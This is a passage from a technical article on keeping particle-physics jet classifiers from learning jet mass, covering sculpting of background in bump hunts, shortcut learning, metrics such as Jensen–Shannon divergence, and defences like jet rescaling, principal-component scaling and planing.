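# Removing nuisance correlations from a neural classifier: mass decorrelation, adversarial training and other defences against shortcut learning

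## Why a classifier should ignore a variable that helps it

A neural classifier is a neural network trained on labelled examples to sort new ones into classes. It gives each new example a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises as one of two classes becomes more likely. Users keep the examples that score above a chosen threshold, a step that physicists call a cut.

Dorigo and de Castro Manzano (2020), in *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics*, show that with the usual loss function and enough data, a classifier's score for an example x approaches a fixed function of the ratio p(x | class 1) / p(x | class 0). Any variable whose distribution differs between the classes can therefore affect the score, whether or not the users want it to.

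A nuisance variable is a quantity that a classifier's score should not depend on, even though it may help separate the training classes. Making the score statistically independent of it is called decorrelation. Particle physicists have studied the problem most closely because the nuisance variable in their searches is usually a mass, and a classifier that uses it can produce evidence for a particle that does not exist.

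### Peaks on a smooth background

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva collides protons, and physicists search the debris for rare particles. They call the events they are looking for the signal, and the ordinary events that resemble them the background. Much of the background consists of jets, which are narrow sprays of particles that software groups into single objects. Jets form because quarks and gluons leaving a collision cannot exist in isolation. Collisions that produce ordinary jets are more than 10,000 times as common as those that produce a Higgs boson, according to *Searching for New Physics in Hadronic Final States* (Schramm, 2023).

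Heavy particles can also end up as jets. The W boson has a mass of about 80 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit physicists use for both energy and mass) and usually decays into two quarks. If the W boson moves fast enough, the sprays of particles from the two quarks overlap, and analysts reconstruct the whole decay as one wide jet. A tagger is a classifier that predicts which kind of particle produced a jet. It can use the pattern of energy inside the jet, since a W jet typically has two dense regions and an ordinary jet has one.

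The other strong clue is the invariant mass. For two objects a and b with energies E and momenta p, Spannowsky (2025), in *Searching for New Physics with the Large Hadron Collider*, gives it as

m = √[(E_a + E_b)² − |p_a + p_b|²],

in units where the speed of light is 1. If a and b came from the decay of one particle, m lands near that particle's mass. Unrelated pairs give values across a broad range. The same sum over all the particles in a wide jet gives the jet mass.

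A new particle should therefore appear as a narrow peak on a smooth, usually falling, spectrum. The search for such a peak is called a bump hunt, and it dates back at least to the discovery of the ρ meson (Kitouni, Nachman and colleagues, 2020, *Enhancing searches for resonances with machine learning and moment decomposition*). In 2012, the Higgs boson appeared as a peak near 125 GeV in the invariant mass of photon pairs. Analysts estimated the background under that peak by fitting a curve to the mass ranges on either side of it, called sidebands.

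Suppose a histogram has five bins, centred on 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 GeV, containing 100, 100, 130, 100 and 100 events. Based on the neighbouring bins, we expect about 100 background events in the middle bin, which leaves an excess of 30. A count of 100 fluctuates by about √100 = 10, so the excess is roughly three standard deviations (a little less if one includes the uncertainty on the background estimate), while a discovery conventionally requires five.

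The bar is so high partly because physicists look in many places. An upward fluctuation of at least three standard deviations has a probability of about 0.13% at one chosen mass, but about 2.7% somewhere among twenty independent masses. For this reason, Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, distinguish the local significance of an excess from its global significance.

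The attraction of the method is how little it assumes. Nobody has to calculate the background from theory. It only has to be smooth.

### How a cut makes a false peak

Sidebands alone cannot find a very rare signal. If each of the five bins contains 10,000 background events and the middle one also contains 100 signal events, the excess is the same size as the expected fluctuation in the background. An excess of one standard deviation is too small to be convincing evidence of a signal.

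In the example, a tagger that keeps half of the signal and 1% of the background leaves 50 signal events on a background of 100, and the excess grows to five standard deviations. For comparison, *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) reports an efficiency above 50% at 1% background efficiency for jets from Higgs bosons that decay to two W bosons.

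That gain depends on the tagger keeping 1% of the background at every mass. Training a network to separate W jets from ordinary jets does not enforce this. W jets have masses near 80 GeV and most ordinary jets do not, so the network gives high scores to ordinary jets with masses near 80 GeV. Leaving mass out of the inputs may not prevent this, because a network can infer it from the other inputs. The table shows how two different cuts would affect data that contain no signal.

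| Bin centre (GeV) | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background before the cut | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Left by a cut that ignores mass | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Left by a cut that favours 80 GeV | 20 | 80 | 300 | 80 | 20 |

Both cuts keep 500 of the 50,000 background events, so they have the same background rejection. But the cut that favours 80 GeV leaves 300 events in a bin whose neighbours hold 80 each. That is an excess of 220 events, more than twenty standard deviations, even though the sample contains no W bosons.

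This distortion of the background's mass distribution is called sculpting. It also leaves only 200 events in the sidebands instead of 400, and a curve fitted to them no longer predicts the background in the middle bin. A real signal of 50 events would sit on top of a background hump whose height can't be estimated from the sidebands.

Kitouni and colleagues produced the effect in a simple simulation. One of their two inputs depended only on mass and peaked at 0.2, on a mass scale from −1 to 1. Half of the signal events clustered around the same value, while the background had no peak. A classifier trained without constraints favoured events near 0.2, so the background events it selected had a sharp peak there.

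Losing the sidebands brings back the dependence on simulation that the method was meant to avoid, because physicists would then have to simulate the hump in order to subtract it. Taggers learn from simulated events and then run on real ones, and Kasieczka and Shih (2020) point out in *DisCo Fever* that the two differ in ways that any analysis has to control. Sidebands are one of the main tools for controlling these differences. In the example, a 10% error in the simulated height of the hump would amount to 30 events, against a signal of 50.

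When a tagger ignores mass, the analysis still uses it in the final histogram, where the sidebands act as a check. This is why Kasieczka and Shih write that the most accurate classifier is often not the best one for an experiment. Schramm reports the same tension in searches, where the taggers that reject the most background often sculpt its mass distribution significantly.

### Is mass a shortcut?

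Outside physics, the most similar problem is shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the user wants the classifier to rely on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the idea testable by sorting decision rules by the data they work on. Both a shortcut rule and the intended solution succeed on the training data and on fresh test data from the same distribution, but only the intended solution also succeeds on data from a different distribution.

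"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. Testing it only on images with the original layout could not have revealed this, because shape, position and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all gave the right answers there.

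The same problem has occurred in medicine. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the image, and based much of its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Mass resembles these cases in that it separates the training classes easily and makes a classifier that uses it look excellent on a standard accuracy test. But while grass is not part of a cow, a mass near 80 GeV is a property of W bosons and will still distinguish them in next year's collisions. A W tagger that relies on mass therefore need not fail on new data in the sense that Geirhos and colleagues require of a shortcut. Mass is unwanted because the score is later used in a search that needs an undistorted mass spectrum.

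Mass also becomes a shortcut in the strict sense when physicists are looking for an unknown particle that decays like a W boson but weighs, say, 150 GeV, because a tagger tied to the W's mass of 80 GeV will miss it. The CMS Collaboration wanted a tagger that did not single out specific masses and did not make the background look like a signal.

Testing for the hospital shortcut requires scans from a hospital that was not in the training set, but sculpting can be detected without a new kind of data, by checking the mass distribution of the background events that pass the cut.

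### Mass, calibration and hospital

People use the word "nuisance" for quantities that behave quite differently, and a method that suits one can be useless for another.

Jet mass is an observed variable with a value for every event, in both simulation and real data, so analysts can train against it, plot the accepted background against it, or adjust the score afterwards event by event. Dorigo and de Castro Manzano note that it is not a nuisance parameter in the strict statistical sense.

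A detector's energy calibration is a nuisance parameter in that strict sense, an unknown quantity that affects the data but is not what the experiment aims to measure. If the detector reads all energies and momenta 1% too high, an 80 GeV jet appears at 80.8 GeV. Many events share this error, and no single event reveals it. Physicists constrain such parameters with separate measurements and let them vary in the final fit, as the Higgs analysts did with the photon energy scale in Spannowsky's account.

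Training a classifier to be insensitive to the calibration takes an extra step, because developers have to simulate events at several values of the calibration parameter and decide how often each value should occur. *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* (2021) treats the parameter as a random variable whose probability density the experimenter chooses. Developers don't have to make this choice for mass, because the events already have a mass distribution.

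The hospital that took a scan is a spurious attribute. Like mass, it has a definite value for each example, and the archive may well record it. But its link with the diagnosis comes from which hospitals contributed to the dataset and how many of their patients were ill. The link can weaken or reverse in data from elsewhere, and a new hospital is a value absent from the training data.

The same equation can still express the goal in all these cases. In *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) developed their method for unknown parameters and observed that it also applies to differences between data sources and to attributes such as gender or age in fair classification.

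### What independence means exactly

Write s for the score, z for the nuisance and y for the class. The usual condition is

p(s | z, y) = p(s | y)

for every value of s and z. Within a class, knowing the nuisance gives no information about the score.

For a peak search, take z to be the mass m and y to be the background. Bayes' rule gives the mass distribution of the background events that pass a threshold t:

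p(m | s > t, background) = p(m | background) × P(s > t | m, background) / P(s > t | background).

If the condition holds, the two probabilities on the right are equal and cancel, so the background keeps its original shape after a cut at any threshold.

In a peak search, the condition normally has to hold only for the background. A discovery claim rests on rejecting the hypothesis that the data contain no signal, so the rate of false alarms depends only on the background. For this reason, Louppe and colleagues restricted the condition to background events in their physics example.

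Hospitals that share a diagnostic score would probably want the score to be independent of the hospital within each class, the sick and the healthy. Any threshold would then miss the same proportion of sick patients in each hospital and wrongly flag the same proportion of healthy ones.

Developers can also drop the class from the condition and require p(s | z) = p(s). The scores for all classes combined must then have the same distribution at every value of the nuisance. This requirement is sometimes odd, because even a perfect classifier violates it if pneumonia is more common in one hospital than in another.

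All of these versions require more than zero linear correlation. In the table above, the cut that favours 80 GeV accepts 0.2%, 0.8%, 3%, 0.8% and 0.2% of the background in the five bins. Because this pattern is symmetric, the linear correlation between mass and passing the cut is exactly zero, but the cut still produces a large false peak.

Kitouni and colleagues stress, however, that full independence is sufficient but not necessary for a peak search, which only requires that the cut create no localised structure. Suppose a cut accepted 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.0%, 1.2% and 1.4% of the background in the same five bins. The score would depend on mass, but the bins would contain 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 events, and a straight line through the sidebands would still predict the middle bin correctly.

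## How a classifier learns a mass it was not given, and how this is measured

The mass of a jet can be calculated from the energies and directions of its particles. A network that receives these therefore has the information needed to determine the mass, even if the mass is not listed among its inputs. The formula for the ideal score shows where the mass enters and why some obvious remedies fail.

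### Splitting the likelihood ratio

Let x be the classifier's inputs for an event, and let S and B stand for signal and background. The ideal classifier ranks events by the likelihood ratio p(x | S) / p(x | B). Any strictly increasing function of this ratio gives the same ranking. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) uses this fact to estimate likelihood ratios with trained classifiers.

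If x determines the mass m, the probability of x is the probability of its mass multiplied by the probability of x given that mass. Applying this to both classes gives

p(x | S) / p(x | B) = [p(m | S) / p(m | B)] × [p(x | m, S) / p(x | m, B)].

The first bracket, the mass factor, measures how much more common a mass is in signal than in background. The second bracket, the conditional factor, compares signal and background events that have the same mass.

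Suppose the background is spread evenly over five mass bins centred on 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 GeV, and the same bins hold 5%, 15%, 60%, 15% and 5% of the signal. The mass factor is then 0.25, 0.75, 3, 0.75 and 0.25. A jet at 80 GeV whose internal structure favours a W boson by 2 to 1 gets a likelihood ratio of 6. A jet at 60 GeV needs a structure that favours a W boson by 24 to 1 to get the same ratio. With a single threshold on the score, a jet at 80 GeV can therefore pass with much weaker structural evidence, so more background passes there.

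The mass factor makes the classifier more accurate but does not help a peak search (Matchev and Shyamsundar, 2019, *Optimal event selection and categorization in high energy physics, Part 1*). If bin i of the final mass histogram holds s_i signal and b_i background events, one measure of the search's sensitivity is the sum of s_i²/b_i over the bins. A cut on mass alone can only delete whole bins, which removes terms from the sum and so cannot increase it. To gain sensitivity, a cut has to remove background from within a bin, and only the conditional factor helps with that. In their simulated example, a single threshold on the full ratio left a background peak under the signal, while a selection that used only the information complementary to mass left the background flat.

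The mass factor can also arise by accident from how analysts assemble the training sample. In *New approaches for boosting to uniformity*, Rogozhnikov, Bukva and colleagues (2014) trained a series of decision trees with simulated decays of a charmed particle as signal and events from a nearby mass range as background, a common way to get real background events. The classifier's inputs were correlated with mass, so it learned to reject the masses the background sample came from. Under the signal peak, where the real background has the same mass as the signal, it accepted about three times as much background as the training region suggested.

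### Why deleting the mass is not enough

If the remaining inputs still determine the mass, deleting the mass as an input does not change the likelihood ratio as a function of the particles. The network only has to learn to compute that function.

Developers sometimes use a few summary quantities that do not fix the mass exactly. Take one such input, u, and suppose that at any given mass it has the same distribution in signal and background, so that it says nothing about the type of jet beyond what the mass does. Its likelihood ratio is still

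p(u | S) / p(u | B) = the average of p(m | S) / p(m | B) over background events with that value of u.

The classifier will give higher scores to values of u that tend to occur with masses near 80 GeV. An input can therefore be useful simply because it carries information about the mass.

Networks can easily compute a jet's mass from its particles. The CMS tagger in *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* receives a list of particles and decay vertices. Its developers also trained it to estimate the jet's mass, and for Higgs bosons that decay to four quarks its estimate was sharper than the standard algorithm's. They meant the same network's classification scores to be independent of mass, so finding the mass inside a network does not prove that its score depends on it. The same caution applies to probes such as those in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic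 Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026), which fitted linear models to a top-quark tagger's internal layers to see which jet properties they encode.

Removing the overall energy scale may not stop a classifier from learning the mass either. *Equivariant Energy Flow Networks for jet tagging* (Dolan and Ore, 2020) trained W taggers on jets with masses between 65 and 105 GeV, rescaling each jet so that its particles' momenta transverse to the beam added up to 1. For both networks tested for sculpting, the mass distribution of the accepted background still shifted strongly towards the W mass.

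A short calculation suggests why. For a narrow jet, the angles between the particles and their shares of the momentum fix the ratio of the jet's mass to its total momentum. All the jets in this test had momenta between 500 and 550 GeV, so the ratio determines the mass to within about 5%, or 4 GeV for a W boson. The rescaling removed the total momentum, which the selection of the sample had already nearly fixed.

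### Jets of different mass look different

Even if developers could divide out the mass factor exactly, the score might still depend on mass, because the conditional factor can be distributed differently at different masses. Its average over the background is 1 at every mass, but its spread can change. Suppose that at 60 GeV it equals 0 for half of the background jets and 2 for the other half, while at 100 GeV it equals 0 for 90% of them and 10 for the rest. A threshold of 1 accepts 50% of the background at 60 GeV and 10% at 100 GeV. A threshold of 5 accepts none of it at 60 GeV and still 10% at 100 GeV.

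Real jets behave this way. *A generic anti-QCD jet tagger* (Aguilar-Saavedra, Collins and Mishra, 2017) describes each jet by 17 numbers that measure how tightly its energy clusters around one, two or more directions. It compares ordinary jets in three narrow mass ranges, near 37, 82 and 270 GeV, and finds that the distributions of these numbers shift between ranges. The distributions also vary with momentum. A fixed threshold on the output of a network that uses these numbers will therefore accept different fractions of the background at different masses and momenta.

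This is an advantage in some searches. *Mass-unspecific classifiers for mass-dependent searches* (2025) attributes its classifiers' success partly to the link between the mass scale and the shape of the background, which they can exploit at every mass.

A toy simulation by Kitouni and colleagues nearly isolates the effect. They removed the input that revealed the mass, leaving one input that did not depend on mass within any single type of event. But the background was a mixture of two types. One resembled the signal and was most common at low masses, while the other was easy to reject and most common at high masses. The classifier's score still depended on mass because the proportions of the two types changed with mass. Here the dependence was linear, so it would not have produced a false peak.

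### Reading the Higgs mass from an image

In *End-to-End Physics Event Classification with CMS Open Data* (2019, first released in 2018), Andrews, Paulini and colleagues tried to remove the mass from a network's inputs but found that the network still learned it. They wanted to distinguish Higgs bosons that decay to two photons from two backgrounds, using simulated events that the CMS experiment had made public. One background consisted of ordinary photon pairs, and the other of a photon and a jet that looked like a second photon.

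The network received images instead of a list of photons. In the simplest version, each image was a map of the central part of the detector that measures photon energies, unrolled into 170 by 360 pixels. Each pixel stood for one crystal, and its brightness for the energy in that crystal. For two photons, the invariant mass formula reduces to

m = √[2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)],

where E₁ and E₂ are the photon energies and θ is the angle between them. The brightness of the two spots gives the energies and their positions give the angle. All the simulated Higgs bosons had a mass of 125 GeV, while the background covered a broad range above 90 GeV, so the mass was an excellent clue.

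To hide the mass from the network, Andrews and colleagues divided each image by the mass of its photon pair. If energy could be inferred only from brightness, every pair would then appear to have a mass of 1. This only delayed the sculpting, because the network learned the mass again as training continued.

They suspect that the network inferred the mass from the shape of the photon showers. A photon deposits its energy in a small cluster of crystals, and dividing every pixel by the same number leaves the cluster's shape unchanged. This is plausible, because their earlier networks could distinguish electrons from photons fairly well by shower shape, although the two look nearly identical to the eye. But they did not isolate the cause, and there are other candidates. One is the energy in each image from roughly 20 other proton collisions. That energy does not grow with the mass of the photon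 pair, so dividing by the mass makes it dimmer in heavier events, which could reveal the mass.

Stopping the training early would have avoided the problem, but they wanted a more reliable safeguard, so they added a penalty for dependence on mass to the training loss. The table compares the results for the central part of the detector. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random signal event scores higher than a random background event, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the Cramér–von Mises measure, which is zero when the score is independent of mass.

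| Classifier | AUC, both backgrounds | AUC, photon pairs | AUC, photon plus jet | Cramér–von Mises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, free to learn the mass | 0.926 | 0.910 | 0.968 | 0.080 |
| Images, mass suppressed | 0.801 | 0.723 | 0.937 | 0.002 |
| Photon momenta only, mass divided out | 0.708 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.002 |

Suppressing the mass weakened the network far more against photon pairs than against the photon-plus-jet background. Real photon pairs contain the same particles as the signal and differ only in their energies and angles. Once the mass is removed, the network can still use the angles but not the absolute energy scale. A jet that imitates a photon also leaves a slightly different shower, and the network could still use this difference.

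Losing the mass itself accounts for only part of the fall from 0.910 to 0.723. A much simpler network, which used only the photons' directions and their momenta divided by the mass, reached 0.767 with an equally low dependence on mass. Andrews and colleagues attribute the image network's lower figure to a shortage of training data, and that figure rose to 0.751 with more events in a wider region of the detector.

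### Measuring sculpting at one cut

Comparing taggers requires at least two numbers, one for how well they reject background and one for how much they distort it. Many physicists measure rejection with R50, which is one divided by the fraction of background that passes when the threshold accepts half of the signal. If 1% of the background passes, R50 is 100. Dolan and Ore's standard network had an R50 of about 87 for the jets described above.

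R50 is blind to the mass of the events that pass. For distortion, Kasieczka and Shih compare the mass distribution of the whole background, P, with that of the background that passes the same cut, Q. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If M = (P + Q)/2 is the average of the two distributions, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where the sums run over the mass bins. The result is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. Kasieczka and Shih use 50 bins and plot 1/JSD, so that higher means less sculpting.

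For example, suppose the background is split evenly between two mass bins before the cut, and 80% of the events that pass the cut are in one of them. P is (0.5, 0.5), Q is (0.8, 0.2) and M is (0.65, 0.35). The two sums are 0.068 and 0.078 bits, so the JSD is about 0.073 bits and 1/JSD is about 14.

Papers also report the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence and comes to 0.27 here. *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* uses it, for example. A reader who mistook 0.27 for a divergence would calculate a 1/JSD of 3.7 instead of 14 and think the tagger far worse than it is. The divergence also depends on the base of the logarithm, and natural logarithms would give 0.051 instead of 0.073. Dolan and Ore use the Hellinger distance, which also runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.23 for the same two bins.

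### Measuring dependence over all scores

The JSD describes one cut. To test all thresholds together, Rogozhnikov and colleagues recommend a measure based on work by Cramér and von Mises. Let F(s) be the fraction of all background events with scores below s, and F_b(s) the same fraction within mass bin b. If the score is independent of mass, these curves coincide in every bin. The measure is their average squared difference,

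Σ_b w_b ∫ [F_b(s) − F(s)]² dF(s),

where w_b is the share of events in bin b. It depends only on the order in which the classifier ranks events, because a cut also depends only on that order. Its largest possible value is 1/6, which it approaches when the mass alone fixes an event's rank. On that scale, the 0.080 that Andrews and colleagues found for their unconstrained network is nearly half of the maximum, though they calculated it with an approximate version of the formula.

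Mutual information is the most general of these measures. It is the number of bits that the score reveals about the mass,

I(s; m) = Σ p(s, m) log₂ [p(s, m) / (p(s) p(m))],

and it is zero only if the two are independent. The JSD is a special case. If someone draws an event with equal probability from the whole background or from the part that passed the cut, the JSD is the number of bits that the event's mass reveals about which sample it came from.

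The difficulty is estimating p(s, m) from a finite sample. One option is to sort events into bins of score and mass. Another is to train an auxiliary classifier to distinguish real pairs of score and mass from shuffled pairs, whose score and mass come from different events. The likelihood ratio it estimates is the fraction inside the logarithm. If the auxiliary classifier is too weak, it will miss some of the dependence and make the score look more independent of mass than it is. *Deep-Learned Event Variables for Collider Phenomenology* (2021) uses such a classifier for the opposite purpose, to find quantities that carry as much information as possible about a particle's properties. *Preserving physically important variables in optimal event selections* (2019) trains a network to minimise the mutual information between its output and the mass of a pair of b-quark jets.

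### What a good value can miss

A measure that averages over all scores can miss the few events that matter. In the earlier example, the cut that favours 80 GeV accepts only 1% of the background but creates a large false peak. The JSD at that cut is 0.16 bits, so 1/JSD is only about 6. But if the score is otherwise unrelated to mass, the mutual information is 0.007 bits and the Cramér–von Mises measure is 0.00004. Andrews and colleagues reached a Cramér–von Mises value of 0.002, which is about fifty times larger, so that value alone cannot rule out a false peak after a tight cut.

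The JSD has a similar weakness if a search uses a tighter cut than the one used to calculate it. The usual cut, at 50% signal efficiency, is only a convention. Dolan and Ore therefore plot the accepted background for successively tighter cuts, and the CMS paper gives its distances at several efficiencies.

The JSD also ignores the order of the bins. The earlier example of a harmless cut, which left 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 events in the five bins, has a 1/JSD of only about 66. A cut that leaves 95, 95, 120, 95 and 95 events has a much better 1/JSD of about 590, but it creates a small peak in the middle. With a hundred times as much data, that peak would be far too large to be a statistical fluctuation. Rogozhnikov and colleagues found a related problem with a measure based on the standard deviation of the acceptance, which had the same value for a narrow peak as for a narrow dip. They also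 tested the Theil index, a measure of economic inequality, which penalised peaks more heavily than dips.

Averaging over a second variable can completely hide a tagger's dependence on mass. Suppose that 80% of the low-momentum jets a tagger accepts fall in the lower of two mass bins, and 80% of the high-momentum jets it accepts fall in the upper bin. In a sample with equal numbers of accepted jets from each group, the distortions cancel and the JSD is zero, but a search that selects only high-momentum jets would still have the full distortion. Momentum is the obvious variable to check, given the shifts that Aguilar–Saavedra and colleagues found, and the CMS paper reports its results separately for different momentum ranges. Kasieczka and Shih tested only jets with momenta between 300 and 400 GeV, so their values may not hold at higher momenta.

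Finally, the JSD measured on a finite sample is never exactly zero, even when the cut is independent of mass. If n background events pass, random fluctuations across k bins produce a JSD of about (k − 1)/(8n ln 2) bits. With 50 bins and 1,000 events, that is 0.009 bits, so a perfectly decorrelated tagger would show a 1/JSD of only about 110. The error grows as taggers improve, because fewer background events pass. Kasieczka and Shih used 770,000 background jets for testing to keep this error small. At a rejection of 100, 7,700 of them would pass, and a perfectly decorrelated tagger would show a 1/JSD of roughly 900.

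The Cramér–von Mises measure also has a floor, about 1/(6n) when each mass bin holds n events, or 0.0017 for bins of 100 events. Analysts can find the floor for the JSD without a formula by randomly drawing as many background events as passed the cut and calculating the JSD for that sample.

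## Changing the inputs and the training sample

The simplest defences change the data before training and keep the ordinary loss function, the number that training minimises. Developers either transform the inputs so that jets of different mass look more alike, or change the training sample so that mass alone no longer separates signal from background. Neither method adds a second network or a penalty to tune.

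### Rescaling each jet

One option is to use only inputs that depend weakly on mass. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions*, describes an early tagger of this kind for Higgs bosons that decay to two bottom quarks. Its inputs were summary quantities, and later CMS networks that process individual particles significantly outperformed it.

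Developers who want to keep the individual particles can rescale them instead. Mass most visibly affects a jet's width. When a particle of mass m and momentum p decays to two quarks, the angle between the quarks is about 2m/p. At a momentum of 1,200 GeV, that is about 0.25 radians for a mass of 150 GeV and about 1 radian for 600 GeV.

In *Meta-learning and data augmentation for mass-generalised jet taggers*, Dolan and Ore (2021) removed this difference by "zooming" each jet. They measured every particle's position relative to the jet's leading particle, then multiplied all the positions by one factor to make the average distance 0.1. They then trained taggers to distinguish ordinary jets from those produced by a hypothetical particle, the Z′ boson, at masses from 150 to 600 GeV.

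Without zooming, a tagger trained at 150 GeV was only slightly better than chance at 600 GeV. With zooming, taggers trained on two or three of the masses reached at least 90% of the AUC of a specialist tagger at every mass. Zooming also reduced the dependence on mass, removing most of the peak in the average score of ordinary jets at the training masses. Checking the average score is a weaker test than comparing mass distributions after a cut, because the average can be flat across masses while the share of very high scores still varies.

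The zoomed taggers still did worse at masses they were not trained on. One likely reason, according to Dolan and Ore, is that the number of particles in a jet varies with mass, and changing the angles does not affect that number.

*A robust anomaly finder based on autoencoders* (2019) goes further and gives every jet the same mass and energy. It first multiplies the energies and momenta of a jet's particles by m₀/m, where m is the jet's mass and m₀ is a fixed value. It then applies a boost, which recalculates the energies and momenta for an observer moving along the jet's direction, at a speed chosen to give the jet a fixed energy E₀.

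Two jets might both have an energy of 800 GeV but masses of 80 and 160 GeV. If m₀ is 80 GeV and E₀ is 400 GeV, the first step gives both jets a mass of 80 GeV, but their energies are then 800 and 400 GeV. The first jet is still narrower, so a classifier could still infer its original mass from its width. The boost lowers the first jet's energy to 400 GeV and widens it, so that the two jets match in both mass and energy.

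The invariant mass formula now gives 80 GeV for every jet, but other traces of the original mass can remain. For example, the number of particles is unchanged. A detector also misses particles below some minimum energy, and the rescaling shifts that minimum by an amount that depends on the mass. Such traces may explain why dividing photon images by the mass did not work for Andrews and colleagues.

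### Scaling by principal components

Taggers that use summary quantities need a different transformation. Aguilar-Saavedra and colleagues standardised each of their 17 inputs against ordinary jets of the same mass. Suppose one input has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02 for ordinary jets near 80 GeV, and a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05 near 270 GeV. A value of 0.12 near 80 GeV and a value of 0.25 near 270 GeV both become +1, because each is one standard deviation above the mean for its mass.

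Standardising each input separately leaves the correlations between inputs, which also change with mass. Aguilar–Saavedra and colleagues therefore sorted simulated ordinary jets into bins of mass and momentum, and applied a further transformation in each bin:

τ → R⁻¹ S R τ,

where τ is the list of standardised inputs. The matrix R rotates them onto their principal components, which are directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated. S divides each component by its standard deviation, and R⁻¹ rotates the result back. For two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 1.8 along one diagonal and 0.2 along the other. S changes both to 1, so the correlation disappears.

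The final rotation, R⁻¹, keeps the network's inputs consistent between neighbouring bins. Principal components are naturally ordered by variance, and two components with similar variances can swap places from one bin to the next. Without R⁻¹, the inputs would jump at the boundary between those bins.

Developers calculate the matrices from simulated background alone but apply them to both signal and background. They must also apply the matrices when they use the trained tagger, so they have to assign each real jet to a bin by its measured mass and momentum.

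Aguilar-Saavedra and colleagues trained one tagger on jets with masses of 65 to 105 GeV and another on jets of 170 to 230 GeV. They tested both on about 1.08 million ordinary jets with no restriction on mass, and neither produced a false peak. Both also remained sensitive to simulated signals outside their training ranges. However, they calculated the matrices from the same simulated jets they used to test for sculpting, so the test did not account for differences between simulation and real data.

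The method also matches only the means, variances and correlations of the inputs. Two distributions can agree on all of these and still differ in their tails, where a tight cut selects events. For example, about 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, while none of a uniform distribution does.

Standardising the background also does not make the signal look the same at every mass. In *Mass Unspecific Supervised Tagging (MUST) for boosted jets*, Aguilar-Saavedra, Joaquim and Seabra (2020) used this scaling to build two taggers, one for masses near 80 GeV and the other for masses near 200 GeV. Each did well near its own training masses but was much less efficient at the other's. A tagger can therefore leave the background smooth and still miss a particle whose mass is far from those in its training sample.

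### Planing

Planing leaves the inputs alone and changes how much each training event counts. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, named the method after the woodworking technique for smoothing a surface. In one version, developers multiply each background event's contribution to the loss by

w(m) = p_S(m) / p_B(m),

where p_S and p_B are the mass distributions of the signal and the background. Signal events keep a weight of 1. The table shows a case with two mass bins and 100 events in each class.

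| | Light bin | Heavy bin |
|---|---|---|
| Signal events | 20 | 80 |
| Background events | 80 | 20 |
| Weight of each background event | 0.25 | 4 |
| Background after weighting | 20 | 80 |

Before weighting, a network could classify 80% of the events correctly from the mass alone. After weighting, signal and background are equally common in each bin, so a network using only the mass would do no better than chance.

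For an ideal classifier whose inputs determine the mass, planing exactly removes the mass factor, p(m | S)/p(m | B), from the likelihood ratio. The weights multiply the background density by this factor, so it cancels and only the conditional factor remains.

Chang and colleagues used planing to find out what a network had learned. They simulated Z′ bosons with a mass of 1,000 GeV that decay to an electron and a positron, and a background of ordinary electron–positron pairs. The network received the energies and momenta of the two particles but not their invariant mass. Its AUC was 0.989 with ordinary training. After training with planed masses, it was 0.494, about chance, on test events with the same weighting. The mass was the only real difference between signal and background in this model, and planing made it useless for classification even though the network could still calculate it.

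They then changed how the Z′ interacts with electrons, so that the electron usually travelled closer to the beam than the positron. A linear classifier now had an AUC of 0.627 after mass planing. When they also planed away this difference in direction, the AUC fell to 0.524.

Planing can also make an input more useful. *Mass agnostic jet taggers* (Bradshaw, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) examines two inputs that measure how tightly a jet clusters around one direction and around two. The first separated signal from background well, but much less well after planing. The second had nearly identical distributions in the two classes before planing and clearly different ones afterwards, because the difference in mass between the classes had obscured a difference in structure.

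Dolan and Ore note that the signal and background mass distributions only have to match, so developers can choose which class to weight. The CMS Collaboration reports that it weighted the signal to match the background for its DeepDoubleX tagger, and weighted both classes to be flat in mass and momentum for its ParticleNet-MD tagger.

The choice affects how much information the sample retains, which is usually measured by the effective number of events, (Σw)²/Σw². In the table above, the 100 weighted background events are worth about 31 unweighted ones, because a few heavy events carry most of the weight. If developers make both classes flat, each class is worth 64 events. They could also match the distributions by discarding events, which Dorigo and de Castro Manzano consider less effective because it wastes data. Matching the background to the signal in this way would leave only 25 background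 events, 5 light and 20 heavy.

Developers usually calculate the weights from a histogram, so some differences remain within each bin. Bradshaw and colleagues found that these differences were most noticeable at the ends of the mass range but too small to affect training significantly.

### Why a planed score can still depend on mass

Planing makes the mass independent of the class in the training sample, so that p(m | S) = p(m | B). This does not imply that the score is independent of mass within the background, which is what a peak search normally requires.

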